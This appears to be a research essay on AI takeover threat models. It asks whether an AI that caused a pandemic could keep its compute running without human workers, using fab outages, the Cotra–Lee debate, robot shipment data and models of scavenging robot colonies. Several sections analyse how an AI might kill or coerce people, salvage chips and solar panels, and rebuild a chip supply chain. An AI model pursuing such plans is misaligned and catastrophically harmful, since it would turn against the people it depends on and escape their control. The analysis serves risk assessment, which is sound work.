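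NXP normally takes about a week to idle a fab safely and another two weeks to restart it. In 2021 it had to stop two fabs without that preparation. It sent most people home but kept about 20 at each site around the clock to watch the machinery and the large tanks of chemicals and gases, which also needed backup power. In a pandemic, even an idle fab would need a small crew and some diesel for its generators.

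### What machines do and what people do

Automation has gone furthest in moving wafers. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes systems that carry wafers through its fabs and software that schedules each tool's work. Other software looks for defects and signs of equipment failure. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* estimates that machines for packing and unpacking wafers save 13 million manual tasks a year.

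TSMC still had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. The number of professionals had grown by about 10% in a year, and the number of technicians by only 2%. TSMC may be automating routine work while hiring engineers for the rest. But the totals include research and office staff, so we can't tell from them how many people a fab needs on each shift.

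Maintenance is much less automated. Technicians regularly clean, inspect and replace parts of the tools, then recalibrate them. More than 97% of the logistics for components isn't designed for robots, according to Shim in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (SEMI is the chip industry's trade association). The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports that maintenance relies heavily on operators' experience, and that workers still record much of it by hand. In a survey, 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix guessed, on average, that automated maintenance was 8.2 years away.

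Samsung has the more ambitious goal of having no workers in its chip fabs by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. That looks optimistic, since SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports that automated maintenance is still confined to isolated pilot projects.

If everyone vanished, a modern fab would probably keep processing wafers for some hours, or at most a few days, until too many tools had stopped and needed a technician. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a test. The exact time may not matter much, since the grid would probably fail within the same few days.

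### Thirteen minutes at Yokkaichi

On June 15, 2019, the Yokkaichi region of Japan lost power for 13 minutes. Toshiba Memory and the American company Western Digital had a joint venture there that made flash memory, the kind of chip that stores data in phones and servers. TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019) reports that the outage affected all five fabs on the site. Western Digital (2019) said it affected both the tools and the facilities that supply them, and expected to lose about six exabytes of memory.

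That was about half of what the company normally received in a quarter (Shilov 2019, *Western Digital*). Nearly all the equipment was working again by July 31, more than six weeks after the 13-minute power cut. Western Digital put its costs at $145 million in one quarter and expected another $170–190 million in the next. Blocks and Files reported an estimate that the world's supply of flash memory would fall by about 25% between August and October.

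The long manufacturing process helps explain why such a short power cut did so much damage. A commenter on Shilov's article wrote that each of these wafers takes about three months and more than 400 steps to make. If so, the unfinished wafers in a fab at any moment represent about three months of output, and ruining half of them would remove about six weeks of supply even if every tool restarted at once. At Yokkaichi, the tools were also idle or working badly for weeks, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from ruined wafers.

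### A month in Austin

The same storm also shut down Samsung's Austin fab on February 16, 2021. According to EMSNow's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung’s Texas-Based Line S2 Fab*, the city's utility had warned the company of the power cut, and the company planned the stoppage in advance. The site was short of water as well as electricity.

The fab still took more than a month to return to full capacity, the trade publication DCD reported. The stoppage affected 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung 300–400 billion won, or $270–360 million. Production had reached 90% of capacity by the end of March, according to SamMobile (2021). ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* reports that a Samsung executive told investors the warning had given the company time to prepare and the recovery went faster than expected.

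NXP's account shows what takes time in a restart. Utilities came back in late February, but the company was still checking the safety of its buildings in mid-March. Each fab had just under 1,000 tools, and staff had to power up, inspect and test every one. They measured particles a thousandth the width of a hair, because finding the cause of even one particle can take a long time. Cold had burst copper pipes and wrecked air handling units that NXP had expected to last as long as the building. Workers cut out the old units, opened the roof, and lowered in new parts with a 350-ton crane.

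All three companies had their engineers, suppliers and contractors available, so these recoveries are close to a best case. Managers would have more warning of a pandemic than of a power cut, and might use it to finish some wafers and leave the tools in good condition. But after a few weeks there might be nobody to keep the pipes from freezing.

None of these fabs made the most advanced processors, so the results may not fully apply to AI chips. The processes at Samsung's Austin fab were several generations old. Newer processes leave even less room for error, so fabs that use them would probably be at least as hard to restart.

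### The Samsung strike threat

In May 2026, during a severe shortage of memory chips, Samsung's unions in South Korea planned an 18-day strike. A court ordered them to keep enough people at work to prevent damage to the equipment and the wafers. The order covered about 7,000 employees, while more than 30,000 were expected to walk out (Song, 2026, *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks*). The protected work included loading new wafers, managing their movement between tools, and running safety systems.

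The figure roughly indicates how many people one company's fabs need just to avoid serious damage, but it comes from a labor dispute in which Samsung had a reason to ask for a high number. Samsung also doubted that the order would prevent disruption. The court could specify which jobs had to continue, whereas a disease would leave a fab with whoever was alive, healthy and willing to come in.

South Korea's prime minister warned that a strike halting production at Samsung could cause direct losses of up to 1 trillion won ($668 million) a day. He put the wider economic damage at up to 100 trillion won if the wafers already in production were ruined, according to Thubron in *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action*. He was trying to prevent the strike, so these estimates may be high.

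Samsung executives reportedly told the union that some customers might refuse chips shipped during a strike, because nobody could guarantee their quality (Reuters, *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike*, 2026). They too wanted to discourage the strike, but the concern is reasonable because a short-staffed fab could produce wafers for weeks before anyone found out that many of the chips didn't work.

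Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that Samsung and its workers reached a wage deal. There seems to be no public record of how well the fabs would run with only the 7,000.

### Suppliers that nobody can replace

Even a fully staffed fab would stop if it ran out of materials or parts. Several of the companies behind an advanced AI chip, including TSMC and ASML, have no real substitute. ASML gets the mirrors for its most advanced printing machines only from Zeiss, a German company. Nearly all high-end processors sit on a base insulated with a film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Nobody seems to have published a full count of such suppliers.

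Losing one of them wouldn't always stop production immediately. A fab could keep using its ASML machines until one needed a part or repair that its own technicians couldn't provide. A shortage of insulating film would stop work once stocks ran out.

Other materials are easier to replace. TSMC lists five suppliers for each of five groups of materials: raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies. Suppose that each supplier has a 50% chance of still operating after a pandemic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one supplier survives in every group is

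(1 − 0.5^5)^5 = 85%

If each group had only one supplier, the chance would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Chip production is therefore much more likely to stop if it depends on five irreplaceable companies than if it depends on 25 companies with competitors.

The 85% figure is too optimistic for a real pandemic, though. One surviving supplier might not make enough for everyone, and suppliers in the same region would lose workers and electricity together. TSMC notes that most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs. This makes deliveries more reliable in normal times, but one regional disaster could stop both a fab and its suppliers.

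### Restarting with the manuals but not the people

In his debate with Cotra, Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain problem, and he suspects that much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

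Some of this knowledge is written down. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and an AI with access to the company's files could read all of them. But TSMC plans its training on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from courses. This split is a common management rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that maintenance depends on operators' experience.

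A pandemic that killed only some of the workers would leave gaps in this knowledge. In an invented example, a fab has 1,000 specialized jobs, and three people know how to do each one. If 42% of the workforce is at work, as in the earlier staffing example, about 195 jobs (0.58 cubed, or 19.5%) have nobody available on a given day. Most of those gaps would close if the absent workers came back. But if 30% of the workers have died, about 27 jobs (0.3 cubed, or 2.7%) have lost all three people who knew them. A wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps in order, so one missing skill could stop the whole line until somebody worked it out again.

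Cotra has two replies to Lee. Companies may train AI systems on this knowledge before any disaster, because automating skilled work in fabs would be profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can start with the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Both are plausible, but neither helps the AI much if the pandemic comes early in the gap period. Companies might not have automated the work yet, and trial and error needs a working fab, with power, materials, and someone to repair the tools after a bad guess. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI gets about four complete attempts in a year, although it could test single steps much faster and run many variations side by side.

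Lee's estimate of decades is a guess, and he says he doesn't know the industry well. The estimate also assumes that none of the staff survive. If most of a fab's engineers lived and its suppliers recovered, restarting production might take months. If only a few survived, several years seems more likely, even with a very capable AI advising them. An AI might also settle for simpler chips that are easier to make.

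### Why losing the fabs would hurt the AI last

A power cut does much less lasting harm to a data center than to a fab. A server can usually restart when the power returns, while a wafer halfway through a process step may be ruined. During the Texas storm, the state's data centers kept running while Samsung's fab was closed, according to DCD.

When a fab stops, chip users also don't feel the effects immediately. Most of the memory that Western Digital lost in June 2019 was not due to reach it until the following quarter. An AI with working hardware would have far longer before a stoppage affected it, since many of its chips would last for years.

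Some effects would come sooner. An AI that had counted on a growing supply of chips to solve its problems would instead have a shrinking one. Servers also need many ordinary chips besides the expensive accelerators. The Austin fab made controllers for solid-state drives, for example, and a server whose only drive controller failed might be useless even if its other chips still worked. Spare parts from other servers could cover many of these failures for years, if something could install them.

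The bigger problem for the AI is that the fabs would start decaying long before it needed them. NXP's buildings suffered serious damage within about two weeks of losing their utilities, even with a crew on site. Skilled workers would be dying or moving away in the same period. If the AI waited until it ran short of chips, its best chance to save the fabs might have passed several years earlier.

The table combines these estimates with those for grids and data centers. "Sudden loss" means everyone vanishes at once, and "gradual loss" means at least half of the staff are lost over several weeks.

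| | What fails first | How soon | How soon the AI is affected | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Power stations without operators or fuel, then the balance of the whole grid | Sudden loss: most likely one to three days. Gradual loss: a few weeks to more than a year | When backup power runs out, about two days after the blackout at full load, or perhaps months at very low load | Good on how grids collapse, weak on how long one would run without staff |
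| Data center | Usually the power supply; otherwise cooling or another shared system | About two days after the grid fails at full load. With power, perhaps weeks or months before a shared system fails | Within minutes at that site | Good on how often chips fail, weak on whole sites without staff |
| Fab | Production, after a brief power cut or a shortage of technicians or materials | Sudden loss: hours to a few days. Gradual loss: probably days to weeks | After several years, when too few chips or spare parts still work | Good on stoppages at staffed fabs, very weak on restarting without the old workforce |

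## How many people does AI depend on, and when might it need none?

Today's AI systems probably depend on the work of tens of millions of people. That number is Ajeya Cotra's guess from her 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, and Lee agreed with it.

A headcount like this is most useful for judging a very deadly pandemic. If a disease killed 99.9% of people, the eight million survivors would be too few to sustain today's AI systems, even if they all worked on the task. If it killed 30%, billions would survive, and the AI's operation would depend on whether the right people were alive, in the right places and willing to work.

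The number also depends on how you count. Esvelt estimates that energy employs 0.4% of Americans, or about 1.3 million people. Data centers use a small part of American electricity, so their proportional share of those workers might be tens of thousands. But a grid with only a few percent of its crews would probably deliver no power. Cotra wants to know how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems, and you can't work that out from a proportional share.

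### Could the number fall to thousands?

Cotra thinks the number of people AI depends on could fall to a few thousand. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the remaining tasks, much as workers in highly automated factories now pick things up and put them down. A small group of willing or coerced helpers might then be enough to sustain an AI that had taken over.

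Lee doesn't find it plausible that thousands of people would be enough, mostly because the work is spread across so many places. Even if robots did 99% of the work at every mine, logging site and cable route, someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%. Lee doesn't know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Even small tasks can require many people when they are spread across many sites. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply chain has 100,000 mines, substations, factories and cable routes, and each needs one person on hand at all times. Covering a full week takes at least four people working ordinary hours, so the sites need at least 400,000 people in total, even if each person has only an hour of real work a month.

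Robots would have to take over that last 1%, and Lee doubts that their hands are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the touch data needed to train robots. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras.

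Lee himself allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. His concern about repair is harder to get around. He describes a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If *N* robots have to be at work and each lasts *L* years, somebody has to repair or replace

*N* / *L*

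robots a year. For 1,000 robots that last a week, that is 52,000 repairs, which a large workshop could perhaps handle. For ten million such robots it is 520 million. If the ten million lasted five years each, it would be two million. Lee makes the same point without the numbers: an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could put up with robots that broke every week. How much repair matters therefore depends on how many bodies an AI needs, which is the thing they disagree about.

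Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful fairly quickly. As with fab work, she expects AI to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. That should work well for packing boxes, but it would be riskier in a power station, where one bad guess could shut down the computers the AI was learning on.

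Collier pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI on each of the thousands of jobs further up the supply chain than on making chips. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn most of those jobs together, just as language models learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time by training on a broad mix of text. This is plausible, but language models learned from text that people had already written, and nobody has a comparable record of physical work such as mending a pump in a mine.

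### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks it has less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra had made a similar forecast in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and added that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably go on living and growing for centuries.

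Lee bases his forecast on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though as far as he knows they needed no technical breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable ones.

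Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots doubled every year, as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably.

Cotra's forecast also includes a second route that avoids ordinary robots. A very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that doing so could take decades. Hardly any evidence exists for or against this route, so it is the hardest part of Cotra's forecast to check.

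They agreed more about what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track how good robot hands are, how many humanoids companies build, and how well general-purpose robots cope with small changes around them. If that technology stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also expect machines of any kind to take over more of the work at TSMC and in power production.

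Lee cares most about humanoid robots, including their cost and ease of repair. He expects companies to prefer specialized machines that do 95–99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids sold, he would conclude that people were still essential. A rapid rise in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.

### The robots of 2026

Factories had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. These are mostly the specialized machines that Lee has in mind, and they still work among many people. China, the largest market, has 193 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every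 52, according to the federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*.

Humanoids are far rarer, with sales of about 7,000 full-size models for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a release from the same federation. Most current uses are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. High maintenance costs are among the obstacles to wider use, which fits Lee's worry about repair.

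Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, the federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutions bought them, and so did companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, were testing fewer than 100 at each plant.

Shipments have grown very quickly since then, though the counts disagree. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. IDC's figures, cited in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid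 robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a world total of over 24,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The firms probably differ over what counts as a humanoid.

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global also disagree about how the robots are used. In Counterpoint's breakdown, reported in 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*, entertainment, research, education and data collection took over 60% of shipments, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. On those figures, only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. "Commercial" may include robots that perform at events or greet visitors, which would explain some of the difference.

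Shipments of humanoid robots more than tripled in a year, which counts somewhat against Lee by the test he proposed. But the robots mostly entertain, collect data or work under supervision, which supports his view. None of these reports describes humanoids maintaining a power plant or repairing one another.

Manufacturers could still ship large numbers of humanoid robots within Cotra's ten years. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030, growth of about 70% a year. If that rate somehow continued, manufacturers would have shipped roughly 17 million humanoids by the end of 2035 and 29 million by the end of 2036. Bank of America's forecast is higher, at 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

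Growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger, so 17 million is probably too high. If each robot lasted only two years, about 11 million would still be working at the end of 2035. But a robot that worked day and night could work more hours than several people combined, so the number of robots is not an obvious reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast. It is much less clear that robots will be able to do the jobs of the people they would have to replace, including repairing robots.

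### Who does what in the supply chain

Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) seems to be the closest thing to the map that Cotra wants. This interactive atlas covers 109 stages of the AI supply chain, from raw materials such as quartz and copper to AI services, and shows 213 links between stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. One chain starts with Brazilian sugarcane and ends with the insulating film inside Nvidia's GPUs. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

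The atlas supports Lee's point that the work is widely scattered. But Globaia doesn't mention counting the workers at each stage or measuring how automated the stage is, so the atlas can't be used to check the guess of tens of millions of workers. Someone could add that data, and TSMC alone would add tens of thousands of people to the count.

A different approach is to follow the money. Trammell, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, asks how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of machines, land and companies, and how much ends up as wages, after tracing it through every supplier. In an invented example, a robot maker receives $1. Its owners keep 20 cents, its staff get 30 cents, and 50 cents go on parts. The parts maker spends nothing on supplies of its own and splits its revenue 40% to owners and 60% to staff. The owners' total share is then

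0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.40, or 40%

Real supply chains have many more steps and loop back on themselves, since steelmakers need machines and machine makers need steel. Trammell handles this with the same kind of input–output table that economists use to estimate the cost of a pandemic. If **v** stands for one dollar spent on the product and **D** shows what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own revenue, then the revenue that all industries receive along the way is

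**v** + **Dv** + **D**²**v** + … = (**I** − **D**)⁻¹**v**

where **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. He multiplies each industry's revenue by the share that goes to its owners, adds up the results, and does the same for wages. The measure is the owners' total divided by the two totals together, which leaves out taxes. At 100%, nobody in the chain would be earning a wage, and the machines could go on multiplying even if everyone died.

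For computers and electronics in the United States, the measure has stayed at about 40% for decades, with no upward trend through 2023. Trammell concludes that self-replicating machines look far off, though he asks others to check his numbers.

This is useful evidence against the idea that the supply chain has been steadily getting rid of its workers, but it measures money rather than people. Crude oil usually scores highest because so much of its price goes to whoever owns the oil, even though extracting it still takes workers. High profits at a chip company would also raise the figure without replacing any workers. The measure could even reach 99% while a few badly paid people still did essential work. The data also stop in 2023, so they don't cover anything AI has automated since.

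### When the gap opens and closes

This scenario couldn't happen if AI became self-sufficient before it could cause a pandemic that killed much of its workforce.

One participant in an online discussion about AI takeover thought robotics would probably reach human level before AI became able to kill everyone, but didn't want to rule out the reverse. There are good reasons to expect robotics to come first. Killing everyone is extremely hard, as RAND's team found, and an AI clever enough to do it would presumably also be good at designing and controlling robots. Companies are also openly spending billions of dollars on robots, while an AI that wanted to release a pathogen would have to work in secret against people trying to stop it.

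This argument is fairly convincing for the extinction version of the scenario but much less so for the others. An AI could lose its maintenance crews in a pandemic that left most people alive. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that AI might be able to kill 90% of people before robotics was ready, but probably not 99%. The commenter gave no evidence for either figure but is right that the answer depends on the death toll.

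Causing a pandemic would also take far less physical work than self-sufficiency. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years but lacked the bodies. If he is right, AI could be clever enough to be very dangerous for decades while still needing people.

Once robots could do every job, the gap might close quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American data on 398 industries to calculate how fast an economy run entirely by machines could grow if it put all of its output into making more machines. After allowing for the cost of robots, poorer ores and construction delays, it estimates that such an economy would double about every 1.2 years with factories running around the clock. At that rate, one million robots would become 32 million in six years. Shifting today's economy to the mix of goods this requires would take several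 more years.

The calculation assumes that robots can already replace people, so it doesn't help predict when such robots will arrive. It also assumes that the economy is intact when the growth begins, but an AI that had just caused a pandemic would start with failing power stations and idle factories.

A model by Alessio Zaccone and two colleagues gives much slower growth. Darik News' *Към 2083 година роботите могат да станат толкова, колкото са и хората* reports that the model projects about four billion humanoid robots in 2100 if people still do most of the work of making them. If robots began helping to build one another after 2050, an assumed date, they would equal people in number sometime between 2083 and 2100. Even in the slower scenario, there would be far more robots in 2100 than the tens of millions of people who may now sustain AI.

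The length of the gap matters because each extra year is another chance for something to go wrong. If the chance that an AI attempts such a pandemic is *p* in any year of the gap, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives about 0.5% over five years, 1% over ten and 4.9% over fifty. The 0.1% is invented, and the calculation shows only how the length of the period affects the result.

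Slow progress in robotics therefore delays the day when an AI could kill everyone and carry on without them, but it also adds years in which an AI could start a pandemic and lose its own compute as a result. It would not add those years if whatever slowed robotics also delayed the AI's ability to cause a pandemic by as long.

The yearly chance also wouldn't stay the same for fifty years. Better monitoring could lower it, and more capable models could raise it. It could be close to zero for an AI that understood how much it still needed people, unless it had some reason not to wait.

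## How might an AI get by without its former workforce?

An AI that had lost its maintenance crews could try to keep running by using robots to collect the chips, solar panels and parts that people had left behind. It could also get survivors to do the maintenance. In several published stories of AI takeover, though, the AI arranges a new workforce before anyone falls ill.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

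In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) wrote that AIs could wipe out humanity and work their way back to running the world "after very little prep work". A commenter objected that robots, chips and solar panels all depend on human industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving behind an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also build more robots from scavenged parts to help collect things, and the robots can repair each other. Byrnes asked what exactly would fail in weeks or months, given that solar cells can work for 30 years.

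The reader replied that the AI would soon lose its electricity as power stations broke down. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He granted that running a chip this way would take more than plugging it in, because home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does. But he thought a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The reader hadn't realized that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that it could then rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

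Byrnes seems to be right that nothing in his setup has to break within months. But the reader conceded only that an AI already living off the grid could recover, and an AI in a large data center would have to get into that position first. Byrnes and the reader may also still disagree about how long recovery would take. The reader had earlier guessed that an AI that hadn't automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because easily reached resources would be scarcer and the AI would be much less capable with very little compute. Byrnes says only that the AI would have all the time in the world.

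The AI would have less time if people were still alive. To simplify the argument, Byrnes assumed that everyone dies, and didn't claim that this was realistic. If many people survived, they would want the same solar panels and batteries as the AI, and some would probably smash any robot that came to take them.

### What the thought experiment assumes

Byrnes assumes that the AI fits on modest hardware, that it already controls some robots, and that skill can make up for crude tools.

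Byrnes's argument depends most on his assumption about hardware. He guesses that an AI as capable and fast as a person will need only about one gaming GPU, both to run and to learn everything from scratch. He means a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet and that works more like the brain. He doesn't think today's language models will ever reach that level, so his argument isn't really about them.

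A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a solar panel produces 400 watts in full sun and gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, it supplies 1.6 kilowatt hours. The number of panels needed to run a computer day and night is then

panels = 24 × power in kilowatts ÷ 1.6

A gaming computer that draws half a kilowatt needs about eight solar panels, which fit on a house. A server with eight data-center chips, enough to run one copy of a large model today, draws about 10 kilowatts and needs 150 panels. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI in September 2027 that still uses computing power about 4,000 times less efficiently than the brain, at least for learning. If one gaming GPU has as much computing power as a brain, that AI would need 4,000 of them, and about 30,000 panels, to learn as fast as a person. The AI would also need batteries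 for the night, unless it shut down at dusk and a timer restarted it in the morning.

Robots are a smaller but real problem. Manufacturers shipped roughly 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but the AI would need at least one that was near its chip and not locked away, with a charged battery and a radio link that worked without the phone network. Somebody, or the AI itself, would probably have had to bring the chip, the panel and the robots together beforehand, which may be part of what Byrnes means by a little preparation.

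Byrnes cites remotely operated robots that students built for about $20,000 as evidence that skill can make up for crude tools. The robots have no fingers, but a person can use them to vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. He adds that people get good at piloting an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, and he expects a sufficiently capable AI to do the same. This is decent evidence for his claim, which Cotra also suspects is true. But making coffee is much easier than rewinding a motor or cutting a gear, and people were around to fix the students' robots.

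### When a colony grows and when it dies

Suppose that a robot needs *T* years to build another one from salvaged parts, including the time it spends finding a chip and a power supply for it and doing its other chores. Suppose also that a robot works for *L* years on average before it breaks for good. A colony that starts with *N*₀ robots will then have, on average,

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *e*^((1/*T* − 1/*L*)*t*)

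robots after *t* years. It grows only if *T* is smaller than *L*, in other words if the average robot finishes its replacement before it wears out.

| | Time to build a robot | Working life | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing colony | 1 year | 2 years | 2 | 24 | 297 | 44,000 |
| Dying colony | 2 years | 1 year | 1,000 | 82 | 7 | 0 |

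The numbers are invented, but they show that the two rates matter far more than a colony's starting size. In the seventh year, the colony that starts with two robots overtakes the one that starts with a thousand.

A tiny colony could still die out through bad luck. If robots break independently of each other, at a steady rate, the chance that a growing colony eventually loses all its robots is

(*T*/*L*)^*N*₀

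With the values for the growing colony, that is 25% for two robots and about 0.1% for ten. Commenters under Alexey Turchin's post on robotic infrastructure disagreed about this. One thought that a single robot, a roomful of equipment and a rooftop of solar panels would be enough, while another expected the robot to wear out long before it could make new chips or panels. A third pointed out that 10 or 1,000 robots would improve the odds, and that a factory might have 1,000. Ten robots in one building could all burn in the same fire, so the 0.1% is too optimistic unless the AI spreads them out.

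A commenter in the same discussion suspected that each robot built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the robot that built it. Suppose each generation in the growing colony lasts 20% less time than the one before. The working life falls from 2 years to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82, so the fifth generation breaks down before it can finish a replacement. But the AI might get better with practice and build robots that last longer than the originals. Nobody has tried this with real robots, so it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

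The number of available chips also limits how many robots the AI can pilot. Some people think a single robot will take 10,000 high-quality GPUs. In that case, if 100 million usable chips were left in the world, the AI could run at most 10,000 robots, and even the first would need a data center with several megawatts of power. If each robot needed only one chip, the limit would be 100 million. Byrnes thinks there are decent GPUs in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in big data centers.

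The stock of old chips would keep shrinking. At the 9% yearly loss rate from Meta's training run, 100 million chips would fall to about 9 million after 26 years, roughly when the growing colony reached a million robots, and to about 900,000 after 50 years. Chips that were never switched on would probably last longer. Batteries would degrade much sooner, because they age even in storage. The AI could use cruder batteries or run only in daylight.

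Sooner or later, the colony would depend on parts it had made itself. If each robot could contribute *m* robots a year made entirely from new parts, the colony would outlast the leftovers only if

*m* > 1/*L*

The growing colony, whose robots last two years, would need *m* above one half. A colony that grew to a million robots using salvage could still die out if it never learned to make chips.

### Would a slower, simpler chip industry do?

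Byrnes accepts that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip supply chain. But he argues that a minimal chain would be far simpler than the present one, because companies have spent decades making chips cheap to produce at large scale and had no reason to keep the supply chain simple.

Byrnes's example is the step that prints a circuit's pattern. ASML's most advanced machines do this with extreme ultraviolet light and a complicated system of mirrors. An electron beam can draw even finer lines, and Byrnes thinks the equipment is vastly easier to build. But the beam draws the pattern bit by bit, like a pen, while light prints a large area at once, so no company could make money using the beam. He writes that an AI with no competitors could fill square kilometers of warehouses with millions of these slow machines.

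It might not need millions. The time a beam takes to draw one layer is

time = dose × area ÷ current

where the dose is the electric charge that each square centimeter needs. Take a dose of 100 microcoulombs, 200 square centimeters of pattern on a full-size wafer, and a beam of 10 nanoamperes, all plausible round numbers. One layer takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A wafer with 50 such layers takes more than three years.

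The colony of a million robots, with one chip each and losses of 9% a year, would need 90,000 new chips annually. At 60 large chips per wafer, that is 1,500 wafers, about a fiftieth of the number affected by the 2021 stoppage at Samsung's Austin fab. Nearly 5,000 electron-beam machines could draw the patterns if every chip worked, or 50,000 if only one in ten did. That is a lot of machines to build, but a million robots might manage it.

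At three years per wafer, learning by trial and error would be very slow. The AI could cut the beam time to about three weeks by drawing a single chip on each test wafer.

Byrnes makes a good case that the AI wouldn't have to copy ASML's machines, but drawing the pattern is only one part of making a chip. The AI would still need the rest of a fab and its suppliers, and electron beams don't make any of that easier. The beam machines also contain good vacuum pumps and plenty of electronics, although the AI could start with machines that laboratories and chip companies already own.

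The AI could also choose simpler chips. Older designs with coarser circuits are much easier to make, but they do less work for the same electricity, so the AI would need more chips and more panels. Byrnes also suggests that brain-like computers might be grown in vats from ordinary biological material, since brains show that such things can exist. Nobody knows how to do that, so it adds little to the case. A simple chip industry looks achievable for a very capable AI with a large, healthy colony and several decades. Whether the colony would ever get that large depends on *T* and *L*, which nobody has measured.

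### Survivors as workers

People could replace the lost workers. They have dexterous hands, heal from most injuries without replacement parts, and already know how to use tools and machines designed for people.

How many the AI needed would depend on how much it wanted to keep. For one small site with its own power supply, a few dozen technical workers might be enough, say 50 people who could look after generators, pumps, cooling, wiring and servers between them. The AI would also have to keep them alive, which takes more people:

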